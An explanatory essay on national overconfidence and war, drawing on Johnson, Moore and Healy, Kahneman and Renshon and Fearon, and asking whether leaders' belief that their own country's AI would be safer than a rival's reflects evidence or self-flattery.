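# National overconfidence: how states judge their own safety, and whether their own AI would be safer than a rival's

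## What states overrate when they judge their own safety

National overconfidence is the tendency of a country's leaders, officials and citizens to overrate its strength, their control over events and the goodness of its motives. Political scientists study it mainly as a possible cause of war. Governments rarely go to war expecting to lose, so before most wars the leaders of both sides are confident, and at least one side's leaders are mistaken. For example, if one government puts its chance of winning at 70 percent and its rival puts its own at 60, the two estimates add up to 130 percent, when they cannot correctly exceed 100. Scholars call this mutual optimism. In *Overconfidence and War* (2004), the political scientist Dominic Johnson traced it to ordinary human self-flattery, though rational leaders who hold different information can fall into it too.

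In *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a later commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Johnson cites his colleague Stephen Van Evera's finding that some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740. The finding covers only wars, so it doesn't show how often leaders were just as deluded in crises that ended peacefully. Johnson's book compares the First World War and Vietnam with the Munich and Cuban missile crises and finds that the illusions were weaker in the two crises, but this comparison rests on only four cases.

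The question of how states judge their own safety has widened to include artificial intelligence (AI) since governments began to compete over it. Prominent people in the United States and China now speak as though their own country's AI would be benign and the other's dangerous. It is hard to tell whether they have good reasons for this view or are flattering themselves without first establishing what people overrate and how to detect it.

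### Positive illusions and the kinds of overconfidence

In *Illusion and Well-Being*, the psychologists Taylor and Brown (1988) reviewed decades of research on how people see themselves and described three common tendencies they called *positive illusions*. People overrate their own qualities; most drivers, for instance, think they drive better than other drivers. People also overrate their control over events, and even think they have more control over dice when they throw the dice themselves. Finally, they overrate how safe they are from harm. Most think they are less likely than their peers to have a car accident, fall ill or become a victim of crime.

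Governments have made similar mistakes. German leaders overrated their own forces against the Soviet Union's in the Second World War. The Russian government overrated its control over events in 2022, when it tried to seize Kyiv at the outset and misjudged Ukraine's resistance, the sanctions and the level of Western support, all of which depended on other people's decisions. States may also overrate their invulnerability. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that states behave as if nuclear deterrence will succeed forever because it has succeeded so far, although it is almost certain to fail in the long run. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. The conclusion that deterrence will almost certainly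 fail depends on the yearly chance not shrinking towards zero, which a believer in deterrence might dispute.

Positive illusions are defined by what people are mistaken about. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) instead sorted mistakes by their form, and found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things.

*Overestimation* is thinking one will do better than one does. A student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her score. Russian planners in 1914 arguably did the same when they chose a three-pronged attack against Germany and Austria at once.

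*Overplacement* is wrongly thinking one is better than others, as when a student believes she came first in her class but half the class beat her. Russia's leaders made this mistake in 1904 when they underrated Japan, which had the better navy and three times as many troops in the region.

*Overprecision* is being too certain of one's beliefs. Van Evera recounts that before 1914, German planners assumed that only an offensive could secure victory, so their Schlieffen Plan called for rapid, decisive attacks on Germany's neighbours. Their error was partly that they made so little allowance for being wrong.

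These forms of overconfidence do not always occur together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming that people are vain. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so they rely on what they expected beforehand, especially when judging others. If everyone expected to score 5 on a quiz and everyone scored 9, a student might sensibly guess 8 for herself and 7 for the rest, underestimating her own score while still believing she did better than the others.

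This has an odd implication for AI. Keeping a very advanced system under control looks like a hard task. If the quiz results carried over, each government would overestimate its own safety and still suppose that its rival was doing better. Leaders who rate their own side as the safer one may therefore know something about the rival, or think the task easy, or be subject to some other bias. (The students had at least just taken the quiz. Nobody has yet had to control a system far more capable than people.)

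### Security and freedom from accidents

In these debates, "safety" can mean either security against an enemy or freedom from accidents with one's own technology. Rendall and colleagues list three dangers in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human: a rival may get there first, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI itself. The first two concern security, while the third would be an accident that could happen even to the winner of the race.

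Steps that improve a country's security against rivals can make accidents more likely, and steps that prevent accidents can weaken its security. A government that waives safety tests so that its companies can release new systems sooner may gain on its rival but raise the risk of an accident at home. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, describe a small commercial example. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person. It had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside competitors'. A leader who says the country will be safer if it wins the race could be right about security and wrong about accidents, and listeners will often not notice which one the leader means.

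### The asymmetric AI belief

*Asymmetric AI belief* here means the conviction that one's own nation's AI would be benign and an adversary's would be malign. The views that matter most are those of elites, meaning national leaders, government officials and the heads of AI companies.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects several American examples, including Vice President JD Vance's warning to European allies against partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology, and OpenAI's contrast between American-led AI and authoritarian AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of congressional hearings in 2023 and 2024, uses the term "AI nationalism" for the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, makes the case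 more fully in *2028* (2026).

Chinese officials describe the reverse. In Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning presented China's approach as people-centred and a force for good. That same month, People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry with false narratives. When the heads of American AI companies called in September 2026 for slower development, and one of them warned of a Chinese lead, the ministry responded by deploring "confrontation and vicious competition" (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance*, 2026). The reversal is not exact, because these Chinese statements concern American motives and barely address whether American systems would be prone to accidents. They also come from state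 media, so they are good evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear but weaker evidence of what its officials think.

The asymmetric AI belief is too broad to test as a whole. It is easier to test if we separate accident risk from misuse risk, a division that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe as standard in the field. *Accident risk* is the chance that an AI system causes great harm that its makers did not intend, including by escaping their control. *Misuse risk* is the chance that people in control of a working AI system use it to do great harm. Each risk can arise at home or abroad, which gives four claims.

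| Claim | What the believer holds | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident risk at home is low | Our AI will do what its makers intend | Safety tests, incident records and outside checks on domestic companies |
| Accident risk abroad is high | The rival's AI is likely to fail or escape control | The same evidence for the rival's companies, where outsiders can get it |
| Misuse risk at home is low | Our leaders and companies will not turn AI to great harm | Legal limits on those in power, and their past conduct |
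| Misuse risk abroad is high | The rival's rulers would use AI for repression or conquest | The rival government's aims, its conduct and the limits on its power |

Few people hold all four claims equally strongly. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown of AI development on safety grounds and, in the same essay, urged the United States to hold back China's progress. Amodei evidently does not think accident risk at home is low. President Donald Trump comes closer to holding all four, but Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him telling Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that AI is "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". Evidence for one claim can also give very little support to another. Courts and a free press, for example,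 might stop a government from misusing AI, but they do not make a badly trained system easier to control.

Some harms don't fit neatly into either accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warn that some harm comes from the situation in which everyone is acting. Their example is European railways before 1914, whose interlocking timetables forced hasty, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise even though the trains ran as intended. Negligence is also hard to classify. One commenter on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, on the online forum LessWrong, placed careless but unintended catastrophes somewhere between accident and misuse. Under the definitions above, negligence counts as accident risk because the makers did not intend the harm. A race that makes companies in both countries careless therefore raises accident risk in both, and gives neither country reason to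 think it is the safer one.

### When a flattering belief is an error

Preferring one's own nation's values is not a mistake. An American who wants AI systems to protect free speech and a Chinese official who wants them to protect social order disagree about what is good, and test results cannot show that either is wrong. Both may also be right that their own country's AI would serve their country better. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, in which case each state would mean something different by "benign". States can be wrong when they go from preferring their own AI to predicting how it will behave or be used, for example that it will stay under control or that a government will not use it against its neighbours.

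A belief that flatters its holder may still be true. Taylor and Brown argue that a person's very favourable view of themselves cannot be called an illusion without further evidence that it is unrealistic. Similarly, one of two rival states may well have the safer AI, and its leaders would be correct to say so. A pleasing belief deserves more checking than a neutral one, but its being pleasing is not evidence that it is false.

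### Three signs of bias

What, then, would count as evidence of bias?

One sign of overconfidence is a set of estimates that cannot all be right. If American leaders think American AI is safer than Chinese AI, and Chinese leaders think the reverse about the same kind of risk, at least one group is wrong. The contradiction doesn't show which. In a larger group of countries, most can correctly rate themselves safer than average. If nine countries have one serious accident each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten are safer than average. Taylor and Brown call it logically impossible for most people to be better than average, but Moore and Healy point out that this is true only of the median, the middle value.

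Another sign is a verdict that changes when only the nation's name changes. A researcher can give two groups the same description of an AI system, telling one group that it is American and the other that it is Chinese. If their judgements differ, the label caused the difference. The test is a fair measure of bias only to the extent that the description already covers what a sensible reader would infer from the label, such as who can inspect the system and who can order its use.

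The third sign is more confidence than a record of being right supports. This can be measured by *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. If an official makes 100 forecasts with 90 percent certainty and about 90 come true, the official is well calibrated. If only 70 come true, the official was too sure, though still right most of the time. Such overconfidence is common in laboratory studies. When people give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the answer to a question such as the length of the Nile, the range contains it as little as half the time, according to Soll, Palley and colleagues in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*.

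Judging whether someone is well calibrated takes a long record of forecasts. If the official had made ten forecasts with 90 percent confidence and got seven right, that would be weak evidence of overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse about 7 percent of the time by chance. With 100 such forecasts, it would be practically impossible to get only 70 right through bad luck, provided the forecasts were independent of one another. No such record exists for superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from related subjects, such as wars, accidents with other technologies and forecasts about AI. How far that evidence applies to superintelligence is a matter of judgement.

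### From individuals to states

Most of the psychology above concerns individuals. Taylor and Brown acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from experiments and from college students, although studies of other people found the same illusions. Johnson applies the findings to governments with a short argument. He wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Who dares wins* (2004), that states are only as rational as the men who lead them.

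That step could fail in several places. A review of Johnson's book in the New York Times Magazine suggested that leaders are more prone to overconfidence than most people, because they are very ambitious and have had few recent setbacks, but experience and expert advice could also make them less so. Leaders also don't decide alone. If ten advisers make independent errors, some too hopeful and some too gloomy, their average will probably be better than a typical single guess. But if all ten put the chance of success 20 points too high, so does their average, and the leader now has ten people in agreement. Committees therefore don't correct errors that their members share, and everyone in the room is likely to share a pride in their own country. Taylor and Brown note that people favour their own group even when the grouping is trivial.

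It is also hard to know what elites believe. Taylor and Brown cite evidence that ordinary people rate themselves as favourably in private as in public, so their self-praise is probably sincere. But a minister trying to deter an enemy, or a chief executive asking Congress for lighter regulation, might say that their own country's AI would be safer than a rival's without believing it. A government might also act on that claim even if its advisers privately doubted it.

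## The view that states overrate themselves because people do

Johnson traces national overconfidence to natural selection. He argues that in the small fights of early human history, people who overrated themselves had an edge over people who saw themselves accurately. They fought harder, and they bluffed better because they believed the bluff. *Dead Certain* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2012) adds that confident fighters may have won over waverers more easily and so ended up on the bigger side. In Johnson's account, positive illusions spread, and today's leaders have inherited them. These illusions are less useful to a leader who directs a mass army from far behind the lines, where the enemy cannot see his confidence, and war has also become much more expensive.

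Johnson doesn't expect governments to correct their leaders' illusions. In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) argue that groups and states tend to make such biases worse, and that states often fail to learn from their failures. Leaders also often escape the consequences of the wars they start. The account holds only if selection favoured overconfidence, overconfident people are readier to attack, groups leave the error uncorrected, and more realistic leaders would have avoided the wars that follow.

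### How overconfidence can pay

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) presents a mathematical model of how selection could favour a false belief. In the model, people who overrate their strength often do better than people who judge it accurately, even though they pick fights that they lose.

In the model, two individuals want a resource worth *r*. Each compares its own strength with its estimate of the other's and claims the resource if it thinks it is the stronger. If only one claims, it gets the resource for nothing. If both claim, they fight, each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. If neither claims, nobody gains anything. An individual's average gain is therefore

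*p*(win a fight) × (*r* − *c*) − *p*(lose a fight) × *c* + *p*(claim unopposed) × *r*.

Everyone misjudges the rival's strength by a fixed amount, too high half the time and too low the other half. Overconfident individuals also overestimate their own strength.

Suppose that a prize is worth 6, a fight costs each side 2, and everyone overestimates or underestimates rivals by 2. A's strength is 11 and B's is 10. If both judge their own strength accurately, A sees B as either 12 or 8 and claims the prize only half the time. B also claims half the time, and A gains 2.5 on average. If A instead adds 2 to its own strength, it always claims and gains 5 on average, because overconfidence stops it from giving up a prize it would have won. The same bias hurts A against a much stronger rival. If A's strength were 10 and B's were 13, an accurate A would never claim, while an overconfident A would claim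 half the time, lose every fight and be 1 worse off on average.

Which effect wins out depends on *r*/*c*, the ratio of the prize to the cost of a fight. When *r*/*c* is above 3/2, Johnson and Fowler find that a population is stable only if everybody is overconfident, by exactly the size of the misjudgement. When *r*/*c* is between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals can last, and so can an accurate population if the misjudgements are small. Below 1/3, underconfidence can take over. In a more realistic version, where the sizes of misjudgements follow a bell curve, overconfidence wins out once *r*/*c* is above about 0.7, so it can spread even when a fight costs more than the prize is worth.

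The best amount of bias also grows with uncertainty. Johnson and Fowler therefore predict that overconfidence will be especially common when people deal with foreign rivals or new technologies, provided that the prize is large compared with the damage from fighting over it. In a nuclear war the prize would be far smaller than the damage, so the model would favour underconfidence. To explain overconfident leaders in a world with nuclear weapons, Johnson has to add that the trait has outlived the conditions that produced it. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the model.

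The model's fighters also follow a crude rule, claiming the prize whenever they feel stronger without weighing its value against the harm a fight could do them. An accurate A who weighed the two would see that claiming was worth the risk even when B looked slightly stronger, and would do as well as the overconfident A. Johnson and Fowler point out that overconfidence makes individuals behave as if they had done this kind of calculation, with much less effort. This might be why selection favoured the bias, but a government with a planning staff can do the calculation.

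The model also covers only beliefs about being stronger than a rival. A rival may back down from a bold claimant, but boldness doesn't make an AI system easier to control. The model therefore doesn't explain why people underrate the risk of accidents at home.

### A simulation of competing states

Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman tested the idea with simulated states. They divided a grid of 900 provinces among 50 states, each of which drew resources from its provinces every turn. A state attacked the neighbour it had the best chance of beating, if it put that chance above 50 percent. The winner took a province from the loser, and a state that lost its capital broke up. When deciding whether to attack, each state multiplied its own resources by a confidence factor, so a state with a factor of 2 rated itself twice as strong as it was. Only real resources affected who won, and neighbours always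 saw a state's true strength, so bluffing was useless.

The overconfident states took over, even though the extra wars they fought were all against stronger opponents. Extremely confident states did badly, but the median confidence factor always ended above 1, between 1.05 and 3.09, when the researchers varied the size of the grid, the number of states and other settings.

Johnson and colleagues give three reasons for the result. Overconfident states fought more often, so they had more chances to become rich enough to keep winning. They also tended to attack weak neighbours at the same time as other states, which forced the victims to split their defences. Finally, when the researchers set the threshold for attacking above even odds, accurate states passed up wars that they would probably have won.

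Most runs ended with a single state left on the map, so the result describes how confident the winners were. It doesn't show that confidence helped the average state, and many overconfident states were destroyed. If 32 states each fought five wars at even odds, and a single defeat destroyed a state, one would survive on average. Its leaders would look brilliant, even though they had survived by luck.

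The advantage also depended on the simulation's rules. It shrank as fighting caused greater losses, and underconfident states did best when all states were willing to attack at worse than even odds. The simulation had no defensive alliances, which would have protected weak states. Johnson and colleagues don't claim that overconfidence still benefits states. They think it more likely that overconfidence now just slows states' adjustment to the rising cost of war.

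### Do overconfident people attack more?

Johnson, the political scientist Rose McDermott and others tested this in *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006). They recruited 200 people, mostly young adults from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, to play leaders of fictional countries in a dispute. According to Kahneman and Renshon's *Hawkish Biases* (2009), players could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing in each of six rounds, and they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash. They could win with a variety of strategies. The experimenters paid them for taking part and told them to expect a bonus if they won.

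Before the game, each player predicted their rank among the 200, with 1 as the best. Real ranks average about 100, so an unbiased group's predictions should too. The players' predictions averaged 72. Men predicted an average rank of 56.5 and women 93.9, so nearly all of the overrating came from the men. Players who ranked themselves highly did no better in the game than others, which suggests that they didn't have private knowledge of their own skill. Players who attacked without provocation had ranked themselves higher than those who did not.

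The last result matters most for Johnson's theory, and it is fragile. Its p-value was 0.049, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twenty. Kahneman and Renshon report that the link was statistically significant only for men. The predictions also measured how individuals ranked themselves against other players in an unfamiliar game, whereas leaders comparing their country with a rival have intelligence reports, advisers and much more to lose.

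In the later experiment in *Dead Certain*, which used more realistic crises, Johnson and colleagues asked 130 men, mostly students, how they would respond as president to a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan and a possible coup in Latin America. Each time, the men chose to appease, negotiate or attack, and rated their choice's likelihood of success from 0 to 10. Those who chose more aggressive options were more confident in them, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.19 (1 would be perfect). It almost disappeared when Democrats and Republicans were considered separately, though it remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how liberal or conservative each man was. Nobody can know whether the hypothetical policies would have worked, so the experiment could not show whether the men were overconfident.

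The men's general optimism about life did not predict aggression, but men who were more confident in the particular plan they had chosen tended to be more aggressive. The first finding fits poorly with a theory that traces wars to everyday positive illusions.

Neither experiment tested leaders. Kahneman and Renshon cite a study in which professional financial analysts were as overconfident as students, though the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman's study of national security officials is more directly relevant. Kahneman and Renshon also cite evidence that Japanese people were much less prone to unrealistic optimism than Canadians. If culture makes that much difference, the leaders of two rival countries may not be equally prone to the same illusions.

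### Other biases that favour hawks

Biases other than overconfidence may also make war more likely. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon imagine a leader who hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove. They argue that ordinary biases will make the hawk more persuasive than he deserves to be, and they discuss seven of them.

| Bias | An experiment or survey | How it could help the hawk |
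|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | 94 percent of professors thought they taught better than their institution's average | Both sides expect to win |
| Fundamental attribution error: explaining what others do by their character and neglecting their situation | Readers thought an essay on Fidel Castro showed its writer's real opinion, even after hearing that the writer had no choice of side | A rival's hostile act looks like proof of lasting hostility |
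| Illusion of transparency: overrating how well others can read one's feelings and motives | Negotiators overestimated how well the other side understood their preferences | Leaders see no need to reassure a frightened rival |
| Loss aversion: minding a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain | People who owned a mug valued it at $7.12, and people who didn't valued it at $3.50 | Each side thinks it is giving up more than it gets |
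| Risk seeking in losses | Most people prefer a 90 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900 | The losing side fights on |
| Pseudo-certainty: treating an outcome as certain when it depends on an earlier event that may not happen | 74 percent chose a "sure" $30 that they had only a 25 percent chance of reaching, but 42 percent chose it when the same odds came in one step | Planners prepare for a war and neglect ways to make it less likely |
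| Reactive devaluation: thinking less of a proposal because a rival made it | Israeli Jews liked an Israeli peace plan less when experimenters attributed it to Palestinians | Good offers fail |

Most of the experiments had nothing to do with war, so the last column is Kahneman and Renshon's inference. In *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, a blogger who expects to be more dovish than either of them complains that they never checked whether each bias on their list could also favour doves.

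Several of these biases could also make leaders less hawkish. Loss aversion makes people cling to what they have, which for a country at peace includes peace. Kahneman and Renshon report that most people prefer a sure gain of $850 to a 90 percent chance of $1,000, so a leader content with the status quo may be reluctant to gamble on a war. They also concede that leaders can be too optimistic about reaching a negotiated settlement. The case for a hawkish tilt is stronger, but much narrower, if it covers only leaders who are already losing or already distrust the other side.

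The authors write that they have "found no deep reason" for the pattern in their list, and they don't present it as a rule without exceptions. Even so, *Fortune Favours the Bold* and *Dead Certain* later cited Kahneman for the view that all the biases he and his colleagues had found promote hawkish decisions.

### Whether groups make it worse

Johnson's claim that groups amplify their members' illusions has less evidence behind it than the claim that individuals have them. *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), an article on presidents and their advisers, states that political scientists still know little about how individuals' biases combine.

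States may amplify the overconfidence of individuals. Kahneman and Renshon cite studies in which groups were more inclined than individuals to put more resources into a failing project. People who had made the original decision were also more inclined to do so. The blog post adds that "Let's stand up for our country" sounds better than "Maybe we'll lose". If advisers choose their words for how they sound, a leader will hear more confidence than the advisers feel.

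In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) ran three large group experiments on biases that included reactive devaluation and risk seeking in losses, and found that groups did not remove them. Co-author Carly Wayne explained in Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) that groups "may be just as likely as individuals" to push policy in a hawkish direction. This counts against the hope that advisers will restrain a biased leader. But it does not show that groups are more hawkish than individuals, and overconfidence was not among the biases that Kertzer and colleagues named. Johnson needs only the weaker claim that groups fail to remove the error, and the evidence for that is reasonably good.

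### Two wars and two crises

Johnson looks for these illusions in four historical cases. He argues that in 1914 and over Vietnam, they led governments to overrate themselves, underrate their adversaries and fight against unreasonable odds. In the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, leaders kept their illusions in check and avoided war.

Munich fits the pattern only in part. Britain and France avoided war by letting Germany take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, came home promising "peace for our time", but German troops occupied Prague less than six months later. Chamberlain may have been realistic about British military strength while badly overrating his ability to manage Hitler. An illusion of control is also a positive illusion, and this one favoured peace.

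Kahneman and Renshon's list includes another possible explanation for American escalation in Vietnam. People who face a certain loss will often take a bad gamble to escape it. A president who thought that withdrawal meant certain defeat might have sent more troops while knowing that the odds were poor. To distinguish this from overconfidence, historians would need to know what chance of success the president and his advisers privately gave the war at the time, because either could have led them to escalate.

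### Confidence that follows the decision

Johnson later changed his account of when overconfidence appears. In *The Rubicon Theory of War* (2011), he and the political scientist Dominic Tierney try to explain why states are often fearful of each other in peacetime but confident on the eve of war. They draw on decision-making experiments showing that people weigh their options fairly evenly before they choose. Once people have chosen, they turn to carrying out the plan, look for evidence that it will work and overrate their control over the result. The theory is named after the river Julius Caesar crossed in 49 BC, committing himself to civil war.

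Johnson and Tierney argue that leaders make this mental shift when they start to believe that war is imminent, which may be well before war is certain. Their new confidence leads them to adopt riskier plans and more provocative policies, which can help cause a war that was still avoidable. The theory fits the result in *Dead Certain* that aggression was associated with confidence in a chosen policy and not with general optimism.

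If deciding to fight makes leaders confident, the comparison of the four cases is also weaker, because the leaders of 1914 would have been more confident than Kennedy or Chamberlain even if something else had caused the war. Overconfidence would be partly a result of the decision it is supposed to explain. Evidence from before the leaders had made up their minds could settle this, but it is hard to find because leaders rarely record when they stopped deliberating.

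### Choosing disasters and judging in hindsight

Johnson chose two wars that are famous as disasters, and other writers on the subject often do the same. War on the Rocks, an American magazine on military affairs, cites Norman Dixon's list of common factors in military failures, which starts with overconfidence and underestimating the enemy. A list drawn only from failures can't show whether these factors cause failure, because victorious commanders may have been just as confident. Finding that 80 percent of defeated commanders were overconfident would be striking if only 30 percent of winners were, but it wouldn't help explain why commanders lose if 80 percent of winners were overconfident too.

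Johnson's later book, *Strategic Instincts*, does include an overconfident leader who won. According to Blumstein's *Leveraging evolved instincts* (2021), Johnson portrays George Washington as overconfident to the point of arrogance and credits his leadership for the American victory in the Revolutionary War. Johnson also notes that other writers have linked Britain's defeat in that war to British overconfidence. He thinks the British differed because they were dismissive of the Americans and failed to press on when they could have destroyed them. He may be right, but overconfidence can easily be used to explain either result. To predict when overconfidence helps and when it hurts, a theory would have to identify the difference before the outcome was known.

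Historians who know how a war ended also tend to find the warnings that leaders ignored and forget the equally plausible warnings that proved false. Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge this tendency but arguably show it themselves. In the 1970s Israeli hawks opposed returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt because the territory would be valuable in another war. Kahneman and Renshon conclude that decades of peace "strongly suggest that the hawks were wrong". But if returning the Sinai had left a 30 percent chance of war, peace would still have been the more likely outcome, and the hawks' worry would have been reasonable.

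The political scientist James Fearon objects that mutual optimism doesn't prove bias either. A fairer test would collect leaders' estimates before the outcome was known, for successes as well as failures. Without such records, a rough substitute is how often countries win the wars they start. Johnson and colleagues cite research finding that initiators have lost between a quarter and a half of their wars since 1500, and most of them since 1945. The figure since 1500 is consistent with leaders judging their chances accurately, because leaders who attack whenever they have a 60 percent chance of winning will lose four wars in ten. The record since 1945 is harder to reconcile with accurate judgment, unless many of those leaders knew they would probably lose and thought staying at peace would be worse.

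## The view that rational states can be too optimistic without any bias

The historian Geoffrey Blainey observed in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. If both expect to win, neither will accept the terms the other is willing to offer. Blainey thought this confidence came from irrational moods and nationalist fervour, a view close to Johnson's. Other scholars kept his observation but looked for a cause other than irrationality. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that even two rational governments can go to war, because each has secrets and reasons to bluff.

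### Why a bargain usually exists

Fearon asks why states fight at all, since war is expensive for both sides and, whatever the outcome, both would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand. Suppose two countries are dividing $100, and either can start a war that costs each country $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

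Conflicting estimates of who would win can remove this room for agreement. Suppose that countries A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion or fight over, with the winner taking everything. A believes that its chance of winning is *pA*, and B believes that its own is *pB*. War would cost them *cA* and *cB*. A expects to get *pA* − *cA* from a war, so it will refuse any smaller share, and B will refuse anything less than *pB* − *cB*. A peaceful division can satisfy both only if these two minimum shares add up to no more than the whole prize:

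(*pA* − *cA*) + (*pB* − *cB*) ≤ 1, which is the same as *pA* + *pB* ≤ 1 + *cA* + *cB*.

If the two governments agree about the odds, their chances of winning add up to 1, and a bargain always exists because war is costly. But suppose A puts its chance at 0.7, B puts its own at 0.6, and war would cost each of them 0.1 of the prize. A then insists on at least 0.6 of the prize and B on at least 0.5, which add up to more than the whole. A bargain exists only if their estimates add up to no more than 1 plus the combined costs of war. Here the estimates add up to 1.3 and the limit is 1.2. If war cost each of them 0.2, the limit would be 1.4, and the same estimates would allow a deal. Leaders who underestimate the costs of war lower the limit.

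The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that the countries can divide the prize. Fearon thinks both assumptions are mild, since states can compensate each other with money or with concessions on other issues. But states don't always find such a compromise. The Franco-Prussian War arose from a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon doubts that anyone thought of proposing that the princes take turns.

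### Secrets and bluffs

Governments might disagree about the odds of winning a war for several reasons. Leaders may believe nationalist talk about the courage of their soldiers, or analysts may reach different conclusions about something complicated, such as an untested weapon. Each side may also know things the other doesn't, such as its war plans or how long its people would support a war. Fearon counts only this private information as a fully rational source of disagreement, because two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate.

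A rational government should also revise its estimate when it learns its rival's. Suppose that A and B both started from even odds and then gathered separate evidence. A's evidence favours A by 7 to 3, so A puts its chance at 0.7, and B's evidence favours B by 6 to 4. If A learns B's estimate and trusts it, A should multiply the odds, which gives 28 to 18 in A's favour, or a chance of about 0.61. A would now accept 0.51 of the prize, but B still wants 0.5, so their demands add up to slightly more than the whole. Once B learns A's estimate as well, both put A's chance at 0.61 and B's at 0.39, and both would rather accept any division that gives A between 0.51 and 0.71 than fight.

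Neither government has much reason to trust what the other tells it. A government that looks stronger or more willing to fight will get a better deal, so it has a reason to exaggerate. If B would claim a 60 percent chance of winning whatever it really thought, the claim should not change A's estimate of its own chances.

Fearon finds this problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight because they expected Russia to bluff, and their foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly he was backing Austria, so Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until late in the crisis. Johnson treats the same war as a case of positive illusions. The two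 accounts are hard to separate here because it was reasonable to suspect a bluff, but it was also what German leaders would have wanted to believe.

The 1904 war between Russia and Japan supports Fearon's argument better. Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. It couldn't use this knowledge in negotiations, because Russia would not have believed mere claims, and explaining the war plan might have ruined the plan.

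Most European observers also expected Russia to win, which Russian vanity can't explain. The main exception was the British, who were Japan's allies and didn't make this mistake because they knew its forces better. Contempt for an Asian army may still have played a part, since one historian Fearon quotes describes many Russians' view of the Japanese military as "derisory".

The political scientists Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub studied secret alliances to find the effects of private information. A government with a secret ally has good reason to be confident, while its rival, not knowing about the ally, sees no need to make concessions. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub concluded that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are stronger than its opponent expects. This supports Fearon's mechanism, although vanity could also make leaders with secret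 allies overconfident.

Fearon also shows that countries can go to war when they agree completely about the odds. Correcting leaders' overconfidence would not prevent such wars. Suppose that whichever side attacks first has a 65 percent chance of winning, and that each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. Each could expect to get 0.55 by striking first, and no division of the prize can give both sides that much. A declining country may also attack now because it fears the terms that a stronger rival will demand later, and the rival can't credibly promise to hold back.

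### Why the wars that happen look overconfident

Leaders can also look overconfident because they are more likely to carry out the plans whose chances they overestimate. Imagine a government that considers 100 possible attacks, each with a true 50 percent chance of success. Its estimates are 20 points too high in half the cases and 20 points too low in the other half, so they are right on average. It attacks only when it puts its chance above 60 percent, so it launches 50 attacks, expects to win 35 and wins about 25. Historians who study those wars will find that it overrated its chances every time. They are much less likely to study the 50 attacks it rejected because its estimates were too low.

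The political scientist Dan Altman calls this the *strategist's curse*, by analogy with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overrated the prize. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes research by the scholar Feiler on the same effect in ordinary decisions. Feiler argues that the more we overestimate an option, the more likely we are to choose it, and that we become too optimistic about our choices if we fail to allow for this.

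A careful enough government would allow for the strategist's curse. If it knew that its chances were usually about even and that its estimates were often 20 points off, it would suspect that an estimate of 70 percent was too high. The curse therefore does require a mistake, but the mistake has nothing to do with self-flattery. A government could make it just as easily when choosing where to build a railway.

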